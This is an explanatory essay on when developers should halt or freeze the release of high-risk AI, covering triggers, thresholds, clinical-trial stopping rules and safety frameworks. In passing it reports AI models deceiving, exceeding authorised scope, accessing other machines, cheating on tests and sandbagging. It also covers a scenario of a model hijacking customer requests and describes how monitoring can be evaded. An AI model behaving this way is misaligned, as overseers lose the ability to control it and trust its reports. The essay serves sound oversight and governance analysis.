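# Halting and freezing the release of high-risk AI: when a risk-triggered stop works and when it backfires

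## What a risk-triggered halt is

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of a finished model called GPT-6.1 Astra. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety tests: staying within the scope a user had authorised and reporting what it had done.

A risk-triggered halt occurs when a developer, or an authority with power over the developer, stops the training, release or use of an AI system because a measurement, test result or incident shows more risk than they had agreed to accept. The trigger is the finding or event that sets off the stop, or a decision about that finding or event. The threshold is the value or description of risk at which the trigger counts as met.

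Emergency stops are much older than AI. Protection systems shut down a nuclear reactor when sensors pick up abnormal signals, stock exchanges use circuit breakers to suspend trading, and lifts have failsafes that engage when the power fails. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, sets out an emergency procedure for AI models already on the market. Its list of possible restrictions draws heavily on one that Shevlane and colleagues published the same year. O'Brien, Ee and Williams noted that there was very little public work on what a developer should do when a released model turns out to be dangerous.

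### Where in a model's life a stop can fall

Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, divide the life of a large AI model into six phases: planning, data collection, training, testing and repair, staged release, and operation under monitoring. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, has three: research, internal deployment and external deployment. Who already has access to the model matters most for a halt, which gives five points at which a halt can happen: during training, during use by the company's own staff, at limited release to selected outsiders, at general release, and after general release.

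Four kinds of stop cover these points, and none of them switches everything off.

| Stop | What it does | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Training pause | Stops or postpones work that would make a model more capable | Released products, the model as it stands so far, often smaller experiments |
| Release freeze | Holds back a new model or version | Existing versions, and staff use of the new one unless someone stops that too |
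| Deployment halt | Stops the use of a system that is already running, inside the company or with customers | Other models, and usually research on the halted one |
| Rollback | Replaces a released version with an earlier one | The earlier version, for the same users |

How early a developer has to stop depends on how dangerous the capability is. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is a safety framework, a published policy that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Under it, a model with a "High" capability cannot be released until its safeguards are adequate, and a "Critical" capability requires safeguards during development as well.

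OpenAI paused only part of its training in summer 2026. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning, the training phase in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold after that. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued because OpenAI wanted their results before starting the large run, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

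Pausing training doesn't restrict a model that researchers are already running. OpenAI had faced this problem a few weeks earlier, when its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) targeted Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The company then stopped running its most capable models on research machines wherever the models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. This was a deployment halt, even though customers lost nothing.

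Use by staff should be a separate stage because a model working inside a company can reach the company's systems. When OpenAI redeployed an internal model with new monitoring in July 2026, it replayed a small set of situations in which the model had earlier taken misaligned actions. The monitoring caught considerably more of these actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be low in severity. In one missed case, the model logged in to other live machines without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to get into other employees' machines.

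A stop during limited release causes little disruption because the outside users are few and known. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, first to organisations in a special access programme, with ordinary paying customers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

How well a release freeze protects the public depends on how safe the models still on sale are. When OpenAI froze the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, customers still had GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna, all released that same month (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). There was reason to worry about those models too, because in simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like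 a good call*).

After general release, the developer can withdraw the model or roll it back to an earlier version. O'Brien and colleagues mention two early withdrawals. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta pulled Galactica, a model that made things up, after three days. Hardly anyone depended on either by then, and O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will hesitate to withdraw a model once many applications depend on it. A rollback also fails if the older version has the same fault, and the developer may then have to withdraw several versions at once.

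None of this works once a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are public, so a halt is useful only before release. When OpenAI postponed an open-weight model in July 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", as quoted in Samaa TV's *OpenAI shocks developers with surprise delay of open model*.

### Measures short of a shutdown

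For models that users reach through the developer's own interface, O'Brien and colleagues proposed a graded set of restrictions, which they called deployment corrections:

- Limits on users: block particular people or groups, or admit only an approved list.
- Limits on access frequency: cap the number of prompts, of calls to other software, of users, or of applications built on the model.
- Limits on features: shorten the text the model can take into account at once, filter its output, stop customers from retraining it, or restrict how far it can act on its own.
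- Limits on uses: forbid high-stakes applications, offer only narrower versions, or cut the model off from web browsing and other tools.
- Shutdown: withdraw the model from the market, cut the power to the machines that host it, destroy it, or bar its return until an independent review approves.

A developer can combine these. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a company raises the number of prompts that customers may send per hour. This makes agents built on the model practical for the first time, and people soon use them to destabilise a small country's government and steal secrets about computer chips. The company restores the old cap but exempts emergency services and similar customers. It lifts the cap again some months later, after identifying the culprits and tightening its tracking.

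In a different scenario, a company withdraws its model entirely. Attackers use a leaked rival model to write prompts that get past the company's filters, and the output eventually includes a method for producing airborne rabies. The company considers keeping access open for trusted customers, but concludes that the attackers could break into those customers' accounts. A partial measure is enough when the developer can identify the dangerous use and block it separately from the rest, which this company could not do.

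Partial measures have weaknesses even when they work as intended. O'Brien and colleagues note that training a model to refuse certain requests steers it away from dangerous output but does not directly remove the capability. Narrow limits also affect legitimate users. OpenAI limited GPT-6 Astra's most powerful cybersecurity functions to a small group of trusted testers, and acknowledged that this would prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing their own vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

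### Five steps that all have to succeed

O'Brien and colleagues took the phases of their response process (preparation, monitoring, execution, recovery) from computer security. For judging whether a stop will reduce harm, it helps to break the process up by what can fail:

1. Notice the danger. Tests before release miss some dangers, among other reasons because a model may behave well when it can infer that it is under test, and because users later find ways to get more out of it. Monitoring has gaps as well. Until summer 2026 OpenAI did not apply its monitoring to every run in which a model used tools.
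2. Decide to stop. Someone with the authority must be reachable and willing. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert about it is false.
3. Carry out the stop. The developer needs control over every route to the model, and has to act before the harm has left the building. Disabling one user's account does not recall a pathogen design that the user has already circulated.
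4. Repair the fault. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed does not necessarily address the underlying problem.
5. Restart only when the fault is repaired. The restart condition is what the developer must show before stopped work or use may resume. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed, in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would amount to a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

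Another scenario from O'Brien and colleagues shows how easily the sequence breaks. A user asks a model to develop a universal antiviral. To get more computing power, the model replaces other customers' requests with pieces of its own problem. About 15% of requests return irrelevant answers, rising to 30% within the next hour. When users mark 3% of responses as unsatisfactory, an automatic limit cuts off all but a few essential customers. By 5 a.m. the security team has concluded that someone or something is tampering with requests. The chief executive is asleep, and the team's leader orders a full shutdown, as the emergency plan allows. The company later finds that the model was responsible, and keeps earlier versions offline until it has checked them for the same behaviour.

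The alarm in this story is weaker than it looks. People see only about a tenth of the irrelevant answers directly, so at first they can mark at most 1.5% of all responses, half the limit. Ordinary complaints aside, the alarm cannot go off until the fault has doubled. The later steps could easily have failed too. If the team leader had needed the chief executive's approval, the hijacking would have continued until someone woke up. If the company had done nothing beyond the automatic cut-off, the hijacking would have continued among the essential customers, who were still receiving irrelevant answers. If the engineers had closed the loophole without checking who was using it, the model could have searched for another, and a hasty return to an unchecked older version might have brought back the same behaviour.

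If five steps each succeed 90% of the time, independently of one another, all five succeed only 59% of the time. A failed stop can still be of some use, since one that comes too late to prevent the first pathogen design can still prevent the second. But a developer that has invested only in the off switch has covered only one of the five steps.

### How a halt differs from a moratorium or a delay

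A risk-triggered halt responds to a finding of risk in a specific system, and it ends when the developer meets the restart condition. A general moratorium on AI needs no such finding. The request that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies made to the US government in July 2026 also concerned the whole field. They asked it to support an international effort to pace AI development, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). People can consistently want a risk-triggered halt without wanting to slow the whole field, or the reverse. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, for example, told the Science Media Centre that developers should slow deployment while such risks remain unaddressed but continue the research needed to understand them.

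Ordinary product delays are harder to separate from halts, because companies postpone products for many reasons. A delay is a halt if a better test result would have let the work go ahead. GPT-6 Astra is a clear case. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in the model, a finding that already carried consequences under its safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the slowdown possibly the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. The delay of OpenAI's open-weight model in July 2025 is a borderline case, because Altman said the company needed time for additional safety tests but did not name a bad result.

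Outsiders often cannot verify what kind of delay they are seeing. Jackson expected people to dismiss the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra as a way to generate interest, but doubted that explanation, partly because investors seemed to be reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

The first question in ordering or judging a halt is whether it prevents harm. A false alarm, meaning a stop ordered for a system that was safe enough, prevents none. A miss, meaning a dangerous system that nobody stopped, leaves all the harm in place. Even a well-founded stop can achieve little because of substitution, when users or developers turn to another system, possibly a more dangerous one. Answering the question therefore means estimating the share of harm averted, which is the part of the expected harm that the stop prevents after users and rivals have reacted.

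A stop may also cause harm. O'Brien and colleagues favoured building the capacity for such stops, but warned that a shutdown could break customers' applications and might cause deaths in some industries. They also warned that careful companies could fall behind careless ones.

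## Choosing the measurements and thresholds that trigger a stop

A developer can base a stop on a model's capabilities, how well its safeguards hold, how its behavior compares with its predecessor's, or an incident that has already occurred. This choice largely determines how early the stop comes and which dangers it misses.

Capability triggers come earliest because they don't depend on anyone misusing the model or on the model misbehaving. But they cause false alarms, since many models that could do great damage never would, given decent safeguards. Capability tests also miss some abilities, and OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

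With a trigger based on safeguards, the developer accepts that the model has a capability and checks whether the protections around it are good enough. OpenAI explained in April 2025 that its teams write one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, and that an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both before advising the company's leaders. It is hard to know what counts as good enough. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests in tests of cyber jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals), up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The National CIO Review's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches 'Critical' Cybersecurity Level*. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker with ten attempts would get through at least once 59% of the time. So the refusal rate means little unless we also know how quickly the developer spots and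 blocks someone who keeps trying.

OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra illustrates a different type of trigger, in which the new model does worse than the old one. A developer that compares two models doesn't have to decide how much deception is acceptable in absolute terms. But the result depends heavily on the model chosen for comparison. The National CIO Review reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, targeted decoy systems in 56% of tests comparable to ones in which Astra kept to its task. A successor that did so in 20% of tests would be an alarming decline from Astra but a large improvement on Sol. And if a developer compares each model only with the previous one and accepts small declines, they add up.

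Detecting small differences also takes many test runs. Suppose that in 1,000 runs each, the old model misbehaves 2% of the time and the new one 3%. Two equally well-behaved models would show a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. With 4,000 runs each, this would happen less than 1% of the time.

Of the possible triggers, an incident provides the strongest evidence, but it comes after some of the harm has already happened, so a stop can avert only what remains. An incident can also reveal a danger that nobody had thought to test for. In August 2026 OpenAI cited both the Hugging Face incident and, separately, the preliminary finding about Astra's cyber capabilities as reasons for strengthening its safeguards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model behind the incident had been running without the company's monitoring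 because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. A wrong estimate of capability can therefore also leave a developer without monitoring, which is a good reason to have several kinds of trigger and to avoid making one depend on another.

### OpenAI's High and Critical tiers

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets consequences for AI capabilities in three fields. It covers only severe harm, which for OpenAI means that thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. A capability is rated High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to such harm, and Critical if it opens a new route with no ready precedent.

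| Field | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole cycle of engineering and synthesis without a person |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without a person, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
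| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Outperforms human research scientists, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months |

A High rating in any field obliges OpenAI to protect the model with strong security controls. In biology and cybersecurity, OpenAI must also have safeguards against misuse before releasing the model outside the company. In cybersecurity, it must have safeguards against the model itself acting harmfully before using it on a large scale internally. At a Critical rating, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Development then requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk, whether or not OpenAI plans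 a release. Because OpenAI writes the standard, it also controls how long the halt lasts.

One of these thresholds would trigger a halt very late. A model meets the time-based definition of Critical self-improvement only after speeding up research fivefold for several months. In three months at that pace, the company would already have made fifteen months' worth of progress by 2024 standards. The alternative definition, a superhuman research agent, could trigger a halt sooner, but only if somebody recognised that an agent had reached that level.

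None of the thresholds triggers a stop automatically. OpenAI runs automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores chosen in advance as signs that a model may have reached a tier. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can either conclude whether the model has reached the tier or ask for deeper study, such as trials in a biology laboratory. The company's leaders make the final decision. If no score reaches its indicative threshold, the group may recommend no further action. This fits poorly with OpenAI's own view that one round of tests gives only a lower bound on a model's capabilities.

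The current version of the Preparedness Framework is version 2, from April 2025. In May 2026 OpenAI also published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy laws in California and the European Union. It sets a lower threshold for harm (more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident) and sorts models into three risk tiers. Its definition of the top cyber tier is almost identical to the Preparedness Framework's definition of Critical. The new document did not replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) called the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August the company announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, which Constantin reported no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building. No new version seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

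### When a stop is worth its cost

A threshold is only useful if crossing it makes stopping the better choice. Whether it does depends on four quantities: the probability p that the system is dangerous, the harm H it would do if it is, the share of harm averted a, and the cost C of stopping. Stopping pays when

p × H × a > C.

The left side is the harm that the stop is expected to prevent. C includes lost revenue and the benefits that users go without, and these losses occur whether or not the alarm was right.

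Finding p requires knowing how common dangerous models are as well as how good the test is. Suppose 5% of models are dangerous, and a test catches 80% of those but also flags 10% of the safe ones. Out of 2,000 models, 100 are dangerous and the test catches 80 of them. It also flags 190 of the 1,900 safe models. Of the 270 alarms, 80 are correct, so a flagged model has about a 30% chance of being dangerous. This is lower than the roughly 80% people tend to expect, because safe models are so much more common that even a modest false alarm rate produces more false alarms than correct ones.

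A 30% chance of harm can be enough to justify a stop, depending on how much of the harm the stop would avert. Suppose the harm is 20 times the cost of stopping, C. If a stop averts half the harm, its expected benefit is 0.3 × 20C × 0.5 = 3C, and the developer should stop. If the model and test are the same but the stop averts only a tenth of the harm, because users and rivals turn to other systems, the benefit falls to 0.6C, which is less than the cost of stopping. The stop breaks even when it averts about 17% of the harm.

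By the same arithmetic, stopping can be justified even after a clean result. Of the 1,730 models that pass this test, 20 are dangerous, or 1.2%. If H = 20C and stopping averts half the harm, the expected benefit of stopping is well below C, so release is justified. If H = 200C, the expected benefit is slightly more than C, and passing the test is no longer enough. For harms on the scale that OpenAI calls severe, a test that misses a fifth of dangerous models may be too weak to justify releasing any model that passes it.

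Nobody knows these numbers. The 5% is a guess for any new kind of danger, and H is even less certain for a catastrophe that has never happened. But even a rough version of the rule helps identify which disagreement matters. Two people who agree that a model is probably dangerous may disagree about stopping only because one of them expects a rival to supply a similar model, and more testing of the model will not settle that.

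### Acting on "cannot rule out"

When OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical tier, it paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, SecurityBrief Asia reported. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, later confirmed that the model met the threshold. More generally, under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence.

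Requiring a stop when the developer "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability, rather than when a model "has shown" it, moves the burden of proof, so unclear evidence stops the work instead of letting it continue. Many tests are better suited to this standard anyway. For example, a model that fails at an easy part of a cyberattack almost certainly can't carry out the whole attack, but a model that succeeds at that part may still be unable to do the rest.

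The looser standard lets fewer dangerous models through but causes more false alarms. The table compares three triggers for the same 2,000 models. The "has shown" trigger catches 40% of dangerous models with 1% false alarms, while the "cannot rule out" trigger catches 95% with 40% false alarms. The net gain is the harm averted minus the cost of all the stops.

| Trigger | Dangerous models caught, of 100 | False alarms, of 1,900 | Chance of danger after an alarm | Net gain if each catch averts 10C | Net gain if each catch averts 100C |
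|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Has shown" | 40 | 19 | 68% | 341C | 3,941C |
| The test above | 80 | 190 | 30% | 530C | 7,730C |
| "Cannot rule out" | 95 | 760 | 11% | 95C | 8,645C |

When each catch averts harm ten times as large as the loss from a stop, "cannot rule out" is the worst of the three options, because losses from false alarms cancel nearly all of the developer's gain. It becomes better than the middle option once each catch averts harm more than 39 times as large as that loss. So the standard makes sense when the harm would be catastrophic or the stop would cause little loss. OpenAI's first response to the Astra finding caused little loss, since only work without the stricter controls had to pause. A developer can reasonably restrict a few activities on suspicion and require stronger evidence for a stop that would cause larger losses.

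A developer that took "cannot rule out" literally would stop everything, though, because no test reduces a risk to zero. A workable version needs a numerical threshold. Under the decision rule, a developer should stop when p exceeds C/(H × a), which is 10% if H = 20C and a = 0.5. OpenAI refers to "appropriate safety margins" but gives no figure, so an outsider can't tell how much doubt would trigger a stop.

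### Stopping rules in clinical trials

Medical researchers have worked on a similar problem for decades. Trial results arrive gradually, and researchers who wait too long to stop leave patients on the worse treatment, while stopping too early can mislead doctors who rely on the result. Large trials therefore often have an independent data monitoring board, made up mainly of doctors and statisticians. The board sees the results for each treatment group, which the investigators usually do not. It compares them with boundaries set before the trial began and recommends continuing, changing or stopping the trial, though the sponsor normally makes the final decision.

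The boundaries are necessary because each additional look at the data is another chance for a false alarm. Researchers conventionally accept a 5% chance of declaring a difference between two treatments that are in fact equal, so they require the difference to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. A standard error is the typical size of a chance fluctuation. But the 5% holds only for a single look. If researchers look five times at equal intervals and stop as soon as the difference passes 1.96 standard errors, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 14%. With ten looks, it is about 19%.

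Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published a widely used remedy in 1979. Their method requires very strong evidence to stop at the first look at the data, then lowers the threshold at each look until it is close to the usual standard at the last. For five equally spaced looks and a total false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold at look k is 2.04 × √(5/k) standard errors.

| Look | Share of the data collected | Boundary, in standard errors | Equivalent p-value for a single look |
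|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.0084 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 0.041 |

The p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the treatments are equal. At the first look, the board would recommend stopping only for a difference that chance would produce about five times in a million. The last boundary is close to 1.96, the usual two-sided 5% threshold for a single analysis, so a trial that runs to the end loses very little by having had earlier looks. Stuart Pocock had earlier proposed the same boundary at every look, about 2.41 for five looks, which makes it easier to stop early and harder to reach a positive conclusion at the end.

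Many trials require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit, because a delay in recognising harm injures people already in the trial, while a mistaken claim of benefit can expose many future patients to a useless drug. The Women's Health Initiative tested a combination of oestrogen and progestin on 16,608 women in the United States. Its planners used O'Brien–Fleming boundaries with a one-sided false-alarm rate of 2.5% for benefit and 5% for harm, and made the harm boundaries stricter for outcomes other than breast cancer because there were several of them. In 2002, after an average of 5.2 years of follow-up out of a planned 8.5, the excess of breast cancer crossed its boundary and a combined index of outcomes indicated net harm, so the trial's monitoring board recommended stopping.

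Trials that stop early for benefit also tend to exaggerate it. In a 2010 study in the medical journal JAMA, Dirk Bassler and colleagues compared 91 such trials with 424 that addressed the same questions but were not stopped early. On average, the relative risk in the truncated trials was 0.71 times that in the others. If a drug reduced the risk to 80% of its usual level in the completed trials, the truncated ones would typically show a reduction to about 57%. The gap was widest in trials with few events. Part of it arises because a trial is more likely to cross a stopping boundary when chance has made the benefit look larger. The study therefore shows that readers should discount the size of the effect in truncated trials, but it doesn't show that the boards were wrong to stop them.

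### What carries over to repeated tests of AI models

Developers test a model at several points during training and again before release, so they face the same problem of repeated looks. With the test from the worked example, a safe model has a 10% chance of a false alarm each time. Over five independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 41%.

The opposite error is more worrying. If a developer adjusts a dangerous model slightly after each failure, tests it again and releases it once it passes, a test that catches it 80% of the time has a 67% chance of passing it within five attempts. Real test results tend to be similar from one attempt to the next, so both figures are too high, but repeated testing still raises the chance of error. Clinical researchers decide in advance how many times they will analyse their data for this reason. An AI developer could likewise fix the number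 of attempts, or at least report how many a model needed.

A test result that triggers a stop tends to overstate the problem, just as trials stopped early tend to exaggerate effects, and this matters when deciding whether to restart. Suppose a model misbehaves in 3% of runs, but a test of 500 runs happens to find 4.5% and triggers a stop. A repeat test will most likely find about 3%, so the engineers will seem to have fixed a third of the problem even if they changed nothing. A developer should therefore retest the model both before and after the repair, preferably on tasks the engineers have not seen.

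Retesting is also much cheaper for AI than for medicine, because nobody has to recruit new patients. After an alarm, the developer could hold the release for the few days that a second, independent test takes. If that test also raises an alarm, the chance of danger rises from 30% to 77%. If it doesn't, the chance falls to just under 9%, below the 10% at which stopping becomes worthwhile when H = 20C and a stop averts half the harm.

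The boundary values used in clinical trials do not transfer to AI. O'Brien and Fleming's figures assume that data accumulate on one unchanging treatment, whereas each stage of training produces a different model. A trial board also counts real heart attacks and cancers, while an AI evaluator usually measures a stand-in, such as success at simulated attacks, and can't wait for enough real catastrophes to reach statistical significance. Demanding near-certainty at the earliest look is sensible for a claim of benefit but a poor policy for a sign of catastrophic danger. Most fundamentally, a model may appear less dangerous because it is being tested, whereas a tumour's growth doesn't depend on whether a doctor is measuring it.

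### Thresholds too vague to bind

All of this assumes that someone can tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues, all then at SaferAI, examined what twelve companies had committed to. They derived 65 weighted criteria from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each framework on each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard). One of two researchers gave each initial score, and two others checked the scores for consistency. Wording such as "we may consider" generally scored lower than a firm promise.

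One criterion was a policy to put development on hold if the required safeguards cannot be achieved. No company scored above 50%.

| Score for a policy to halt | Companies |
|---|---|
| 50% | Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI |
| 25% | Amazon, G42, Magic, Microsoft, NVIDIA |
| 10% | Google DeepMind, Naver |
| 0% | Cohere |

The scale is coarse, so OpenAI's instruction to halt development at Critical earned the same 50% as xAI's statement that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". The halting policy also counts for only about 3% of a company's total, so the overall scores, from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, are a poor measure of readiness to stop. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they measured published promises, and that a company may do more or less than it has written down. Anthropic's score is for the May 2025 version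 of its policy, which it replaced in February 2026 with one that no longer commits it to pausing on its own.

The thresholds themselves were a more basic problem. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for quantitative risk thresholds, and several relied on phrases like "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful". No framework contained a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. The frameworks also included little that resembled a trial's monitoring board. Seven companies scored zero for internal audit, and none promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

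Some thresholds became vaguer over time. Google DeepMind once gave twice the 2020–2024 rate as an example of "substantially accelerating" AI research, but later dropped both the multiple and the dates. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds, and the final framework, published in August, no longer had them. The study does not establish why xAI removed them, but a threshold that a company can delete after a model has crossed it gives outsiders no assurance. For the same reason, clinical researchers set their stopping boundaries before seeing any data.

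### Tests that run out of room

A precise threshold is useless if the test can no longer measure capabilities at that level. A test saturates when the best models get nearly everything right, so it can't distinguish a model just over the threshold from one far beyond it. The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) noted in its February progress report that most of the tasks in its original set took people eight hours or less, so it had to build longer ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November the best public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, models would saturate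 a test with room for an eightfold improvement in less than a year.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single value. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in human times, as large as the usual difference between one person and another, would move the time horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28–47%. Such errors hardly affect a forecast of the general trend, but they matter a great deal for a threshold. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error of a factor of 2.3 could trigger a stop more than four months too early or too late.

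Equal steps on the scale also differ in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the measure for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A tenfold safety margin below the threshold could be ample in one part of the range and almost nothing in another.

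Longer tasks help only where a computer can check the answer. For its November update, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. In another test, the models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These results suggest that the models still lack some of the judgement that research requires. A threshold for automated research depends on measuring that judgement, which is awkward because people have to score each answer.

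An evaluator can instead measure how much AI is speeding up research inside a company, but that evidence is hard to interpret and harder to share. Anthropic gave METR extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to combine it. If a threshold were based on such evidence, outsiders would largely have to trust the judgement of those who had seen it.

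### Models that behave differently under test

A model may also do worse on purpose when it can tell it is being tested, which researchers call sandbagging. Suppose the dangerous models in the worked example did this half the time, so the test caught 40% of them instead of 80%. The chance that a model that set off the alarm was dangerous would fall from 30% to 17%, and the chance that a model that passed was dangerous would rise from 1.2% to 3.4%. The developer would see fewer alarms and might well take that as a sign that its models were safer.

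If a model sandbags, meaning it deliberately underperforms on a test, OpenAI plans either to find a testing method that overcomes this or to assume a cautious upper limit on the model's abilities. Both responses depend on someone detecting the sandbagging. When METR evaluated GPT-5 before its release, it used AI to review the model's written reasoning and concluded that sandbagging was unlikely. The review also found many cases of cheating, described in METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). Unlike sandbagging, cheating inflates test results, because the model gets credit for tasks it has not properly solved. METR drew further confidence from OpenAI's answers to a checklist about how it had trained and tested the model, but warned that the approach would need considerable work as models improved.

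The method depends on the written reasoning being a fair record of what the model is doing. At the second of the three loss-of-control tiers in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a model can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. At the third, monitoring can't reliably rule out that the model is evading human control. By definition, monitoring fails at about the point where the developer most needs it. Of the two standards, only "cannot rule out" still triggers a stop there.

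### The incentive to test less

If a bad test result can stop a product, a company has a reason not to test. In the worked example, 270 of 2,000 tests raise an alarm, so a company that skips the test avoids a 13.5% chance of having to stop. It can defend skipping the test with the same rule, because without a test p stays at 5%. With H = 20C and half the harm averted, the expected benefit of stopping is then 0.5C, which is less than C. The rule would therefore allow the release of an untested model but not of one that had failed a test.

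Testing and monitoring also cost money. The monitoring that OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face incident adds roughly 20% to the computing power required, according to Constantin. Few companies have committed to testing on a regular schedule. Seven of the twelve in the study by Stelling and colleagues scored 10% or less on this measure, including OpenAI, which scored zero. Anthropic, which had specified both a time interval and an increase in computing power that would prompt new tests, scored 100%.

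A company has little reason to skip a test if a missing result has the same consequence as a bad one. Under the rule OpenAI proposed in September 2026, for example, a company without safety documentation would have to stop training. It could still choose an easy test, so someone other than the team waiting to release the model should decide which tests count.

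## Automatic stops and stops decided by people

Most stops could be automatic, decided by people, or a combination of the two. In a nuclear reactor, control rods drop into the core within seconds when sensors detect dangerous conditions, and nobody has to approve it. At OpenAI, if test results suggest that a model has reached the company's Critical tier, an advisory group reviews them and the company's leaders decide what to do.

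The most obvious argument for an automatic stop is speed. People need time to see an alert, understand it and find someone with the authority to act, and they may be asleep when it arrives.

An automatic rule also lets a company commit to stopping before it knows what it will have to give up. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required the company to slow development of Astra until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The current version of that rule was 16 months old by then, so the company's leaders did not have to write one when a valuable product was nearly finished.

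Finally, an automatic stop doesn't depend on a committee that a manager with a launch date could lobby. The manager can still lobby whoever writes the rule, though, and a company can weaken a written promise, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause.

The main argument against automatic stops is that they act on every alarm, including false ones. If false alarms are common, staff lose a lot of work and will want to raise the threshold or disconnect the alarm.

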